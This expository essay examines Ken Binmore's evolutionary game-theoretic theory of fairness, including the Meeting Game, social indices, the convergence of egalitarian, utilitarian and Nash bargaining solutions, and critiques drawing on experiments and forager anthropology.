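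Rawls could use the milder test because he thought people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions. Harsanyi also relied on what he called moral commitment. In Binmore's view, both men invented an agency to enforce the imaginary deal. He cites Hume's argument that promises can't bind anyone until people have a convention of keeping them. If even a real promise depends on convention, a promise nobody made can hardly be the foundation of a society's conventions.

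Binmore also asks how an inner power to commit oneself could have survived evolution. He argues that if people had this power, they would use it to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but nearly all experimental subjects who play for money end up choosing hawk, the uncooperative strategy, after about ten rounds. This is evidence against a strong and general power of commitment, but not against a weaker one that works among friends or in particular situations.

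Rawls's natural duty is a claim about what people ought to do, so Rawls could accept that they often fail to do it. But Binmore wants to explain how fairness norms arose, and a duty can help explain that only if people act on it. He concedes that anyone with a theory based on duty would have to give up a lot to accept his defence of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion, because he denies that people have any natural duties.

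The egalitarian result requires people to have no commitment at all to the draw. Suppose Eve feels guilty about calling for a new one, and the guilt lowers her payoff by 10 units. At location 8, a new draw is then worth 26 minus 10, or 16, which is what she already has, so she has no reason to ask for it. Guilt of 5 units is enough to keep her at location 7. People with weak consciences might therefore settle somewhere between the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions. Seabright thinks there is overwhelming evidence that people care about more than themselves and their kin, so he would expect many people to have such feelings.

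### Why would Adam accept a new draw?

Adam gains 36 at location 8, and a new coin toss would give him only 26 on average. If the toss does not bind Eve when she loses, it is unclear why her demand for another should bind him. Binmore lets Eve reject the result but still holds Adam to the rule that allows her to demand a new toss. In his comment on Binmore's lecture, Sugden mentions this right to a new toss among the features that separate the theory from those of Harsanyi and Rawls.

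Binmore answers that the game of morals is a fiction. According to Ślepowroński, Binmore compares himself to a novelist who invents people but takes the rules of their world seriously. He works out what would happen if the right of appeal were binding. Adam then goes along with the result because he expects Eve to, whatever he thinks of her imaginary rights.

This explains why people would keep using a norm with a right of appeal once they had one, but not why they acquired it instead of a utilitarian norm. If everyone expected others to choose the location with the largest sum, Adam and Eve would both go to location 8. If Eve went elsewhere in protest, she would lose her gain of 16. She could complain that a new draw would be better for her on average, but nobody would have to act on her complaint.

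Adam could also reject the procedure and propose that they bargain as themselves. With equal bargaining power they would go to location 7, where he gains 30 instead of 24. Seabright asks why people would use the veil when they could bargain, and that question is therefore hardest to answer for the person who would do better by bargaining. Binmore can repeat that fairness is for occasions when there is no time to bargain. He also expects the indices to adjust over time until Adam has nothing to gain from bargaining, but that gives Adam no reason to prefer location 6 until then.

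Repetition can sometimes sustain the largest sum without a philosopher-king, which is a further difficulty. Suppose that luck decides each morning who is in Adam's position and who is in Eve's. If they always go to location 8, each gains 26 a day on average. Whoever is in Eve's position that day can insist on location 6, but both will then go there every day afterwards. She gains 8 more units today and loses an average of 2 on each later day. She does better to accept location 8 if she expects at least four more days, which means that the chance of another day must be at least 80 per cent.

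People whose positions keep changing can therefore sustain the utilitarian deal without an enforcer, for much the same reason that foragers can sustain food sharing. Binmore's egalitarian result is more plausible where the differences between people last, because someone who will always be in Eve's position can't expect to make up her losses later. But the egalitarian deal is also harder for a permanent Adam to accept, since he has no prospect of needing the same protection.

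### Officials are players too

In a modern state, courts and tax offices do much of what the philosopher-king was supposed to do. But their officials are players in the game of life too, and Binmore thinks that bureaucracies tend to end up serving the people who work in them. In his lecture he accepts that Harsanyi's argument fails if government officials have personal interests like everyone else's.

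Whether enforcement is external depends on the game being analysed. If Adam and Eve sign a contract to meet at location 8 and a court will fine whoever breaks it, the court is outside their two-person game, and they can rely on the utilitarian deal. If the game includes the whole society, the judge is a player too, and nobody is left outside to enforce a constitution. Binmore therefore expects any deal in this larger game to be self-policing.

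This distinction causes trouble for his account of early humans. Binmore counts mockery and ostracism by one's peers as external enforcement, and he says that strong peer pressure would lead to utilitarian norms. Yet he thinks that foragers disciplined one another in this way. A band that treated Eve's demand for a new draw as an offence could use the same methods to keep her at location 8. Binmore replies that our ancestors can't have had sophisticated enforcement when they first acquired a sense of fairness. This may be true of the earliest stages, but laughing at someone and refusing to share with them are not sophisticated. He needs a reason to think that a band would punish people for cheating on the social contract but not for trying to reopen it.

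Binmore still thinks there is a good case for a utilitarian state. It rests on a separate argument of Harsanyi's, about an ideal observer who judges what is good for society. The observer chooses between gambles as consistently as a rational individual does, and he considers only Adam's and Eve's expected utilities. He values a coin toss between two policies at the average of his values for the two, and Adam and Eve each do the same with their own values. Because this holds for every pair of policies, the observer's value must be a weighted sum of Adam's and Eve's utilities. With a different formula, such as their product, his value for some tosses would differ from the average of his values for the two policies.

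In his chapter in the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, Binmore complains that this argument gives an ordinary citizen no reason to care what the observer thinks. Harsanyi could say only that she has a moral obligation to pursue the common good. Binmore thinks utilitarians should stop trying to convert individuals and instead address their doctrine to governments, which can make people comply. If those in power want the state to act as consistently as a rational person, and also accept Bentham's principle that each person counts for one, they should maximize the sum of utilities. Binmore acknowledges that this is paternalism. He accepts coercion in principle, since few people would pay their taxes in full and on time without it, but he wants someone to watch those who use it.

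Binmore's *A Utilitarian Theory of Political Legitimacy* gives the state the more democratic role of enforcing the laws that people would make for themselves under ideally fair conditions. Here the citizens supply the goals and the standard of comparison. They could sensibly choose location 8 behind the veil because they know the state will hold them to it. A state with honest officials would therefore allow a larger total than self-policing fairness does. As its officials become less reliable, people have less reason to agree to deals that depend on them.

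### How egalitarian is the result?

The egalitarian solution can be very unequal when the indices are unequal. If Adam's index is 1 and Eve's is 17, the solution is location 2, where he gains 2 and she gains 34. Ślepowroński makes this one of his main contrasts between Binmore and Rawls. The people behind Rawls's veil are essentially alike, so they have no basis for giving one of them less. Binmore's parties bring their culture's judgement of what each person is worth, which reflects people's relative power. Ślepowroński also lists Christoph Schmidt-Petri's *Binmore's Egalitarianism* (2006) among the critiques of the theory.

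The status quo can have a similar effect. Suppose that Eve would get −8 instead of 2 if she and Adam failed to meet. With equal indices, the egalitarian solution would move from location 6 to location 7, because each would now gain 30 there. Eve would get 22 instead of 26 only because she would do worse without a deal. The utilitarian solution would still be location 8 because, as Philosophical Disquisitions notes, a utilitarian does not care where people started.

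Seabright suggests that so many societies between the age of foraging and the modern era might have been highly unequal because some of their members could not leave. Many of these societies relied on slaves. If he is right, a society can be very coercive without anything like Binmore's philosopher-king, because the masters were not enforcing a deal that the slaves would have accepted behind a veil of ignorance.

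Binmore would not regard any of this as a refutation, since he uses "egalitarian" only for a rule of proportion. Even so, the rule protects each person from losing when a new option appears, which the utilitarian rule does not. Suppose an eleventh meeting place opens, where Adam would gain 50 and Eve 10. A utilitarian with equal indices would move the pair there from location 8 because the total rises from 52 to 60, even though Eve would lose 6. Under the egalitarian solution, gains stay in a fixed ratio, so a new option can benefit one of them only if it also benefits the other.

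## Why does the fair outcome end up at the Nash bargain?

Under the egalitarian rule, Adam and Eve could meet almost anywhere, depending on their social indices, so Binmore has to explain what the indices will be. He argues that imitation keeps changing them until a fair deal gives people what they would have got by bargaining face to face. In the Meeting Game, this takes a society that began with equal indices from location 6 to location 7.

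### The short, medium and long run

In the short run, Adam and Eve's tastes and their standard for comparing gains are fixed, and they apply both to whatever problem comes up. In the medium run, their personal preferences stay the same, but their empathetic preferences change as they copy people who do well, and the social indices change with those preferences. In the long run, personal preferences change too. For example, two housemates will divide tonight's washing-up by the standard they already have. Over several years, they may give an evening of cooking more or less weight than they do now, and over generations, people may stop minding dirty dishes.

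The move to location 7 happens in the medium run, and Binmore calls the point where it stops an empathy equilibrium. To test for one, he imagines that a party behind the veil of ignorance could make everyone believe that she held any empathetic preferences she chose. She judges the results by the preferences she really holds. If neither party would gain by lying, their preferences are in empathy equilibrium.

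### When it pays to misstate the standard

Suppose the indices are equal and nobody enforces the deal, so each party must be content with either role. If both are honest, they choose location 6, and each gains 24 whoever turns out to be Adam.

Suppose the first party falsely claims that ten of Adam's units are worth only nine of Eve's. To seem content with either role, she must gain ten units as Adam for every nine as Eve. The second party is honest and must gain the same amount in both roles. If they bargain as equals and can alternate between neighbouring locations, they agree on a deal that gives the first party about 29 units as Adam and 26 as Eve, and the second party between 20 and 21 in either role. The lie raises the first party's average from 24 to nearly 28.

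The second party could gain by the same lie. If people who profit from a claim come to hold it sincerely, and others copy them, the shared ratio of Adam's index to Eve's rises to 10 to 9 and the fair deal moves slightly toward location 7. Each party then has a reason to claim a still higher ratio. This incentive disappears at a ratio of 3 to 2, where an honest party gains 30 as Adam and 20 as Eve. Claiming 5 to 3 would reduce her gain as Eve to 18 without changing her gain as Adam, while claiming 4 to 3 would reduce her gain as Adam to about 27 without changing her gain as Eve. Either lie leaves her worse off, so a ratio of 3 to 2 is an empathy equilibrium.

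This calculation already assumes that the parties bargain behind the veil in the way Nash described, so the convergence result is not independent evidence for Nash's solution. In his comment on Binmore's lecture, Sugden identifies this assumption as the point where Nash's theory enters. He thinks the argument is weakest where Binmore claims that social evolution selected this way of bargaining.

It is also unclear how imitation could reward a lie told behind an imaginary veil. If people are sometimes Adam and sometimes Eve, the averages are real, and those with a profitable standard will do better and attract imitators. But someone who is always Eve loses whenever Adam's index rises, so she has good reason to resist. Adam and Eve then bargain over the indices instead of the meeting place. They may well end up at location 7, but the veil will have contributed little to that outcome.

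In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore claims only that we can predict the indices in principle, under ideal conditions and in a fixed context.

### Why the three solutions meet

The table applies indices of 3 for Adam and 2 for Eve to the Meeting Game.

| Location | Adam's gain divided by 3 | Eve's gain divided by 2 | Sum of payoffs, each divided by its index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 17 | 20.0 |
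| 3 | 4 | 16 | 22.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 22.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 14 | 22.3 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 22.3 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 22.3 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 22.3 |
| 9 | 13.3 | 3 | 18.7 |

The rescaled gains are equal only at location 7, so that is the egalitarian solution. Location 7 also maximizes the utilitarian sum, tied with every other location from 3 to 8, and it is the Nash bargaining solution.

A diagram shows why the fair outcome ends up at the Nash bargain. It plots Adam's gains on the horizontal axis and Eve's on the vertical axis, with the status quo at the origin.

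- The egalitarian solution is the last feasible point on a straight line from the corner. The line's slope is Eve's index divided by Adam's.
- The utilitarian solution is where a falling straight line just touches the feasible set. This line falls exactly as steeply as the egalitarian line rises, because both slopes come from the same two indices.
- The Nash bargaining solution is where a curve just touches the feasible set. All points on the curve have the same product of gains, and at each point it falls as steeply as a line from the corner to that point rises.

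If the indices make the egalitarian line pass through the Nash bargaining solution, the utilitarian line has the same slope as the curve at that point, so it touches the feasible set there too.

In the Meeting Game, the line from the status quo to location 7 rises 20 units for 30 to the right, so its slope is 2/3 and Eve's index is two thirds of Adam's. (Binmore inverts this ratio in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?* but gives it correctly in the later paper.) The edge of the feasible set from location 3 to location 8 is a straight line that falls 2 units for every 3 to the right. The utilitarian line lies along this edge, so six locations tie. If the edge were curved, location 7 would be the only utilitarian solution.

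Once the indices have settled, it no longer matters much whether anyone enforces the deal. People would choose location 7 if the deal had to be self-policing, and they have no reason to prefer another location if there is an enforcer. Followers of both Harsanyi and Rawls could approve of location 7, as could two hard bargainers who gave no thought to fairness.

### What fairness does before the indices adapt

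If fairness and bargaining produce the same outcome, an appeal to fairness can save time but cannot change who gets what. It can change the outcome only while the indices still reflect earlier circumstances.

Suppose the indices have settled at 3 to 2, and then Eve starts to gain twice as much as before from meeting Adam at any location. Bargainers would still choose location 7, because every product of gains has doubled. Adam would gain 30 as before and Eve would gain 40. But if they apply their old indices under the egalitarian rule, they meet at location 8 about two days in three and at location 9 otherwise. Adam then gains about 37 on average and Eve about 25. Under the utilitarian rule, they meet at location 3, where he gains 12 and she gains 64.

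In the short run, therefore, the egalitarian norm gives Adam a share of Eve's good fortune, while bargaining gives him none. Enforcement also matters again, because the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions are now far apart. In the medium run, the ratio of the indices should move from 3:2 toward 3:4. The pair then return to location 7, and Adam loses his extra gain.

How much difference fairness makes depends on whether circumstances change faster than the indices do. A fairness norm could make the most difference in the sort of case Ślepowroński describes, where a society is stuck at an old, inefficient equilibrium after a new technology has widened its options. If such changes come often, the indices may never settle. Binmore's theory does not specify either speed, so we cannot use it to tell how many current norms have reached the end of the process.

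### Need, ability, effort and status

Because the indices end up reflecting the Nash bargain, Binmore can predict how they vary with people's circumstances. According to Le Pargneux, he expects a person's index to rise with need and ability and to fall with effort and status. Status also raises the person's status quo payoff.

The prediction about effort can be consistent with the common view that hard work earns a larger share, because the index governs a person's gain after subtracting the cost of the work, and the amount of goods the person receives can move in the opposite direction. In an invented example, Adam and Eve divide 100 loaves, and both get nothing if they disagree. Each person's utility is the square root of the number of loaves he or she receives, minus the cost of any work. The table shows the Nash bargaining solution and the corresponding index ratio.

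| Adam's situation | Loaves for Adam | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Adam's index, if Eve's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Eve's | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 1.00 |
| Must do work that costs him 2 units | 58 | 5.59 | 6.51 | 0.86 |
| Does the same work at a cost of 1 unit | 54 | 6.33 | 6.81 | 0.93 |
| Does no work, but each extra loaf matters as much as the last | 67 | 6.67 | 5.77 | 1.15 |

When Adam has to work, he gets 8 more loaves, but they don't fully make up for the effort, so his index falls. If he is more able and the work takes him less effort, he gets fewer loaves than if he found it hard, but his index is higher.

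The last row represents need. Le Pargneux explains that, in Binmore's theory, need makes people readier to take risks and therefore tougher negotiators. If Adam needs nearly all the loaves to get through the winter, the later ones matter to him as much as the first. He will then risk losing a moderate share for a chance of a large one, so Eve has to concede more.

This is a narrow idea of need. A hungry man may instead be desperate for any deal. His status quo is worse than Eve's, and the first few loaves matter enormously to him. Under Nash's solution, both facts reduce his share. Binmore's prediction that need raises a person's index is plausible for people who are short of some target, but much less plausible for people who are desperate for any deal.

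Higher status raises a person's total payoff but reduces their share of the gains from cooperation. Suppose Adam becomes so popular that he gets 28 instead of 4 when he and Eve fail to meet. The Nash bargaining solution moves from location 7 to location 8, and his payoff rises from 34 to 40. But he now gains only 12 by meeting Eve, while she gains 16, so the ratio of his index to hers falls from 3:2 to 3:4.

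In his lecture, Binmore predicts that people everywhere will think it fair for a person of high status to get a smaller share than someone humbler. This fits badly with his example of the poor relation at dinner, who was expected to take less of a popular dish because of his low position. Binmore could say that the relation's place at the table was already part of the bargain, or that the diners' indices had not yet adapted. But if he can choose the status quo after seeing who got what, almost any division will fit the theory, so a fair test would have to fix the status quo first.

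### Other routes to the Nash bargain

Other theorists have reached Nash's solution, or something close to it, without a veil of ignorance. Peyton Young did so in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) with people who only follow precedent. In his model, random pairs from two populations, such as landlords and tenants, bargain by naming demands. Each person looks at a sample of recent bargains and usually makes the demand that would have done best against it, but occasionally someone makes a demand at random. Nobody knows the other side's preferences or tries to be fair.

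The Meeting Game shows how this leads to Nash's solution. Suppose that populations of Adams and Eves have settled on location 7, where Adams ask for a gain of 30 and Eves for 20. If a fifth of the Eves in an Adam's sample mistakenly asked for 24, he would do as well by asking for a safe 24 as by asking for 30, which would succeed four times in five. If a fifth of the Adams in an Eve's sample mistakenly asked for 36, she would do as well by asking for a safe 16 as by asking for 20.

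At location 6, fewer mistakes are enough, because an Eve lowers her demand from 24 to 20 once a sixth of the Adams in her sample ask for 30. At location 8, an Adam lowers his demand from 36 to 30 once a sixth of the Eves in his sample ask for 20. Random mistakes therefore upset these two conventions more easily than the one at location 7, and the others more easily still. When mistakes are rare, the populations spend almost all their time at location 7 in the very long run.

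Young's result changes if one population is better informed. If Adams look at more precedents than Eves do, it takes more mistakes to change their minds, so the stable bargain favours them. If some people move between the two populations, the stable division of a cake is half each. Reaching the stable bargain also takes time, especially when people consult many precedents. Someone who consults ten past bargains may change his demand after seeing two mistakes, but someone who consults a thousand would need to see about two hundred.

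André and colleagues, whose theory Le Pargneux summarizes, argue that moral judgement itself relies on the Nash product. People need others to choose them as partners, and someone who takes too much today may find nobody willing to cooperate tomorrow, so each person has to weigh immediate gains against reputation. André and colleagues argue that the best way to do this is to maximize a generalized Nash product in every interaction. In their view, natural selection gave people a moral sense that works out this solution and makes them feel a duty to give others what the solution assigns them. They apply the idea to property, violence, punishment and obligations to kin as well as to sharing.

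This theory and Binmore's make the same predictions for settled problems but different ones for new problems. When Eve's gains suddenly double, people who calculate the Nash product with equal weights should immediately judge location 7 fair. People who apply their old indices behind a veil of ignorance should favour location 8 or 9 until the indices adapt. An experiment could in principle distinguish the theories if it tested people soon after such a change.

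Most economists who study bargaining have concentrated on parties in symmetrical positions and paid little attention to proportional solutions, as Debove, Baumard and André (2017) note in *Correction*, a short addition to their article *On the Evolutionary Origins of Equity*. They mention one exception, Ehud Kalai, who showed in 1977 how bargainers might keep their gains in a fixed ratio from one problem to the next. Their article explains why people think those who contribute more should receive more. In their simulations, individuals produce a resource together and choose partners according to how they divide it. Strategies that reward people in proportion to their contributions do best.

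The reason is competition for partners. Suppose a strong worker adds 6 units to any joint project and a weak one adds 3. Two strong workers could produce 12 and take 6 each, so a strong worker will not accept less than 6 from a weak partner if she can easily find another strong one. Two weak workers could produce 6 and take 3 each, so the weak partner will not accept less than 3. So when a strong and a weak worker produce 9 together, they divide it 6 to 3.

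Nash's solution gives the same answer if each worker loses 1 unit by looking for a new partner. The status quo is then 5 for the strong worker and 2 for the weak one, and they split the remaining 2 units equally. A worker's contribution affects the division here by changing what that worker could get elsewhere. If strong workers could not find other partners, the weak worker would have no reason to accept only a third.

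These models make Binmore's predicted outcome more believable, since people could reach it by following precedents, guarding their reputations or competing for partners. But they also weaken his case for the original position, because a Nash-like division in a settled society does not show that anyone reached it by imagining that they might be someone else.

### Is this still morality?

On Binmore's account, a society's idea of fairness eventually approves whatever its members could have got by bargaining. Suppose Adam becomes able to punish Eve for refusing to meet him, so that she gets −8 instead of 2 when they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution moves from location 7 to location 8, and her payoff falls from 22 to 18. People who still apply the old indices can't object that she is getting too little, because the egalitarian rule also measures her gain from −8. Under those indices,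 the pair should go to location 8 about five days in six and to location 9 otherwise, which would leave her slightly worse off than always going to location 8. Once the indices have adapted, people will sincerely call location 8 fair. A critic can reasonably say that the theory has replaced morality with power.

Binmore accepts most of this description. In his lecture, he argues that fairness evolved as a way of balancing power and was never a substitute for it. He thinks moral philosophers go wrong when they expect fairness to overrule the powerful. Le Pargneux quotes his view that the indices reflect "the historical accidents frozen into the power structure". Binmore also denies that explaining our feelings this way devalues them, since they are no less fine if the stories we told about their origins turn out to be fables.

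His answer rebuts the charge that he has explained morality away. People who share a dish by a fairness norm avoid a quarrel, and they may feel real indignation when someone takes too much. Two people who bargained as themselves would need neither the norm nor the indignation. The theory explains both, and it explains why the powerful cannot get everyone to accept a new division just by announcing it. Binmore thinks people will reject a reform as unfair if it violates their established standards, whoever proposes it.

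The answer is less successful against the objection that fairness has no content of its own in a settled society. If the indices had fully adapted, nobody who used them could say that a lasting arrangement was unfair because it rested on a threat. Yet people do say this, sometimes about arrangements that have lasted for generations. Binmore can reply that the indices never fully adapt, but when Adam gained the power to punish Eve, she had no ground for complaint under the old indices either. He can also reply that these complaints become common only when the balance of power has begun to shift. To defend this empirical claim, he would need to show that the shift usually comes before the complaints.

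Binmore doubts that a campaign against slavery could have achieved anything in the ancient world, where a thinker like Aristotle regarded barbarians as slaves by nature. He thinks reformers have to work out which other equilibria their society could reach with the power available to them before asking which of these would be best.

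## Does the evidence on human fairness fit the theory?

Binmore means his theory to describe how people actually judge fairness, so evidence about people can count against it. He supports it with psychological research on equity, anthropological accounts of hunter-gatherers, and bargaining experiments, several of which he ran himself. Some critics read the same experiments as evidence that people are less selfish than he assumes.

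### Equity theory

The psychologist J. Stacy Adams developed equity theory in the 1960s. It holds that people think a relationship fair when what each person gets out of it is in proportion to what they put in. Early experiments often concerned pay. Researchers led some workers to believe they were earning more or less than they deserved, then measured how much work they did. Binmore traces the idea back to Aristotle and counts it as empirical support for the egalitarian solution, under which people's gains over the status quo are proportional to their social indices.

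The two theories have the same form but concern different quantities. Equity researchers typically compared pay with work, whereas Binmore's gains are in utility, after subtracting the disutility of any work. In the earlier example of the loaves, Adam got a larger share when he had to work, but his index fell. An experiment showing that people give harder workers more money therefore does not show whether the workers' gains in utility are proportional to anything.

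Any division that benefits both parties is also proportional to some pair of indices, so finding a proportion does not by itself test the theory. At location 3 in the Meeting Game, for instance, Adam gains 12 and Eve gains 32, which is fair if their indices are 3 and 8. A real test would be to work out two people's indices from one problem and use them to predict what the same people think fair in another problem of the same kind. If they follow the egalitarian rule, the ratio of their gains should stay the same when the options change.

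Birkeland (2011), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, reports an experiment in which people bargained over a pot to which they had contributed different amounts. Participants first typed out a text and earned credit for correct words, at a high or low rate assigned at random. Pairs then bargained over their combined credit by taking turns making offers, and each refusal shrank the pot by 4 per cent.

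In 15 pairs, both people had typed the same amount at the same price, and all 15 split the money equally or almost equally. Of the other 97 pairs, 49 per cent still split it equally. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, 96 per cent of participants supported principles that would justify unequal shares in such cases.

Contributions clearly mattered, but bargaining power may explain why equal splits were still so common. After the typing, both people lost the same proportion of the pot by waiting, so two purely selfish and equally patient bargainers would have split it almost equally however much each had typed. The results fit Binmore's account of the short run, in which a norm from everyday life leads people away from the Nash bargaining solution. They also fit any other theory in which people care about what each person has earned.

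An example from Birkeland shows why "share in proportion" may not settle an argument. Suppose Adam produces three units, each worth a third of a dollar, and Eve produces one unit worth 3 dollars, leaving 4 dollars to divide. Dividing by number of units gives Adam 3 dollars, while dividing by value gives him 1 dollar. If each favours the principle that suits them, both claim 3 dollars. In Birkeland's model, two people who care strongly about fairness but hold different principles never agree, whereas two selfish people always do. Binmore needs people to share a standard of fairness, because appeals to fairness are meant to prevent quarrels and can cause them when people's standards differ.

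### Hunter-gatherers

Binmore thinks that our sense of fairness dates from when all humans were foragers, so he looks to the foraging societies that survived into the twentieth century. His examples come from the Kalahari, the African forests, the Andaman Islands, Greenland, Australia, Paraguay and Siberia. He says anthropologists largely agree that these peoples had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, on strikingly equal terms. He argues that groups so far apart, in such different environments, are unlikely to have these habits in common unless something in human nature produces them.

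Binmore doesn't suggest that foragers are especially kind. Murder and infanticide are common in these societies, and people hide food when they think they can get away with it. In some of them, sharing is what anthropologists call tolerated stealing. Eve grabs some of Adam's food because she thinks he has too much, and if the others agree, he can't do anything about it. Binmore adds that we would find the constant envious watching hard to bear.

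The anthropologist Christopher Boehm explained the absence of bosses in foraging bands by what he called reverse dominance. He argued that some members would like to dominate, but the others join forces to stop them, first with criticism and ridicule and in extreme cases by killing them. This fits Binmore's idea that fairness balances power, because a strong hunter may be able to beat any one of his companions but not all of them together. Boehm's account also implies that equality depends on the weaker members' ability to combine, and could disappear if they lost it.

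One objection is that foragers vary. The peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast of North America lived mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering, yet they had hereditary nobles and kept slaves. Binmore limits his claim to "pure" foragers, whose economy resembles that of our ancestors before agriculture. He could exclude the Northwest coast because its people stored large quantities of salmon. But some prehistoric foragers may also have lived beside rich fisheries, so he would need archaeological evidence that such groups were unusual.

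Another objection is that most of the foragers anthropologists have studied lived in deserts, dense forests or the Arctic, on land that farmers did not want. Where food is scarce and unpredictable, sharing is especially valuable as insurance. Prehistoric foragers also lived on better land, where they may have shared less. Seabright adds that a society can divide its food equally and still be quite hierarchical in status.

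Even if Binmore has the facts right, foraging bands may share habits because they live in similar circumstances. He thinks that a society's social contract evolves along with its economy, and he doubts that universal principles underlie the social contracts that arose after agriculture. If economies explain the differences among farming societies, they might also explain the similarities among foraging bands.

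Tolerated stealing shows how this could happen. In the earlier food-sharing example, the finder loses only 2 units by giving up half the food, but someone with nothing would gain 10 from that half and so will fight harder for it. The finder may give it up without imagining being the other person. The forager record is good evidence that small groups can maintain equal sharing without a government, but it doesn't show that their members reason behind a veil of ignorance.

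### People come to call the usual outcome fair

*Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) provides the most direct laboratory evidence for Binmore's account of changing standards. In the experiment, 252 students at the University of Michigan played Nash's demand game for lottery tickets, in groups of twelve. Each ticket added one percentage point to a player's chance of winning $10. The first player could get up to 10 tickets, but the second only up to 5. Players changed partners unpredictably and spent about half their time in each role.

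Before the real games, each student played ten practice games against computer opponents whose demands moved toward one of four targets: the egalitarian solution with equal indices, the Nash bargaining solution, the utilitarian solution, or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most each could get.

The table shows the targets and how far, in tickets, the groups' median demands were from them at the beginning and end of 40 real games.

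| Target | First player's tickets | Second player's tickets | Distance at the beginning | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The practice games influenced where groups started, though the utilitarian target was the hardest to teach. Groups trained on the egalitarian and utilitarian targets then moved away from them, while those trained on Nash's solution stayed close to it. The experiment can't distinguish Nash's solution from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because demands moved in small steps, which created a range of equilibria that included both.

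After the last game, the students used the same display to show what they thought would be a fair amount for each player. A group's median answer closely followed its median final demand, which accounted for 73 per cent of the variation between groups. For individuals the figure was only 14 per cent, so members of the same group could still disagree a good deal. When asked whether people ought to "play fair" in this sort of situation, about 35 per cent said yes, and the rest thought it acceptable for people to use whatever bargaining power they had.

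After a session of about half an hour, groups trained on the egalitarian target ended up calling quite unequal divisions fair. This is striking support for Binmore's claim that ideas of fairness adjust to the results of bargaining. But the students may have been reporting what had become normal, or justifying what they had done. Nobody tested whether they would apply the new standard elsewhere or object if someone broke it.

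The experiment also provides little evidence about how fairness selects one equilibrium from many. The experimenters made it slightly uncertain which demands were compatible, which left equilibria only near Nash's solution, as in his own model. Players trying to get more tickets would end up there whether or not they had any idea of fairness.

The students faced a real veil of uncertainty, since they kept changing roles. Over many games, each would have averaged 6 tickets per game at the utilitarian target, 5.65 at Nash's solution and 4.1 at the egalitarian target. Groups still drifted away from the utilitarian target, which fits Binmore's view that such deals don't last when nobody enforces them. But they also left the egalitarian target, although both players' tickets were worth the same and equal indices would have been a natural choice. Unequal indices could have developed within half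 an hour, but a simpler explanation is that the players followed their incentives.

### Ultimatum games and small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knows this should offer very little. In experiments, however, people usually make fair offers and reject unfair ones, even after gaining experience. Many economists have concluded that people care about fairness for its own sake.

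Binmore (2006) points out in *Why do people cooperate?* that any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game. For example, if responders reject anything less than half, proposers do best to offer half. Responders then have little reason to change, because they hardly ever receive an unfair offer.

Andreozzi's *Ken Binmore* (2022) illustrates this with a game in which a proposer either splits 4 euros equally or keeps 3 and offers the responder 1. Suppose that 90 per cent of proposers make the fair offer and 90 per cent of responders would reject the unfair one. A proposer who switches to the unfair offer earns 30 cents on average instead of 2 euros. A responder who starts accepting unfair offers gains only 10 cents on average, since just one proposer in ten makes them. Proposers therefore learn to be fair much faster than responders learn to accept unfairness. Once all offers are fair,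 the norm can last if at least a third of responders would reject an unfair one.

The example explains how a fairness norm can survive among people who learn to earn more money, but not why anyone rejects money from a stranger. Binmore attributes these rejections to habit. People are used to dealing with the same partners repeatedly, where punishing unfair treatment benefits them, and they bring this habit into the laboratory.

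Anthropologists found some evidence of such habits when they took these games to fifteen small-scale societies. Jean Ensminger ran a public goods game in one of them, the Orma of East Africa. Players decided how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone, and a selfish player would contribute nothing. Binmore quotes Ensminger's report that her assistants at once recognized it as "the harambee game", after the Swahili word for village collections to build things like schools. The Orma contributed generously, although the game had no penalty for refusing. Ensminger suggested that they were following the rules of a real harambee, where people who don't pay face penalties.

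This is a strong example of people bringing a norm from daily life into an experiment, as Binmore says they do, but it concerns contributions to a common project rather than a comparison of gains behind a veil. Michael Alvard, another of the anthropologists, concluded from the research project's results that people do not play fair everywhere. This doesn't contradict Binmore, who expects standards to vary between cultures, but it doesn't show that the same deep structure lies beneath them either. To test for that structure, researchers would have to vary need, effort, ability and status in many societies and see whether judgements of fairness move in the same direction in each.

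### The 2006 dispute

In 2006 the journal *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* published an exchange about *Natural Justice*. Seabright and Gintis agreed with Binmore and the philosopher Don Ross that morality evolved, but argued that Binmore relies too heavily on self-interest and fear of punishment. Binmore and Ross replied.

Seabright's main factual objection is that foragers could not have watched one another closely enough for the folk theorem to explain their cooperation. A hunting party often has to split up in the forest, and someone who finds honey or berries alone can eat some and hide the rest. When cheating is easy, suspicion and mistaken retaliation should also be common. Binmore replies that watching one's neighbours takes almost no effort in a small community, and that people in his own village enjoyed it. This reply is reasonable for life in camp, but not for a person alone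 in the forest. Meat from a large animal is much harder to hide than honey, so if fear of detection explains sharing, people should share large game more reliably than food they can eat unseen.

Seabright asks why foragers did not simply bargain. If they met and watched one another too rarely to do so, determined cheats would have destroyed many of the arrangements that fairness was supposed to select. Binmore answers that fairness evolved before language, when our ancestors could not yet negotiate. This avoids the dilemma but makes twentieth-century foragers weaker evidence, since they could all talk. It also makes the last steps of his evolutionary story harder to believe, because creatures without language would have had to act as though they could become someone else.

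Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objects to the folk theorem. He argues that its equilibria lack dynamic stability when there are several players, so a population would not reliably return to one after a disturbance. He also denies that moral rules are solutions to Nash's bargaining problem. In his view, evolution disposed people to reward kindness and punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off, a trait called strong reciprocity. Gintis, Henrich and colleagues (2008) later argue, in *Strong reciprocity and the roots of human morality*, that people take pleasure in acting ethically and need not be seeking personal advantage.

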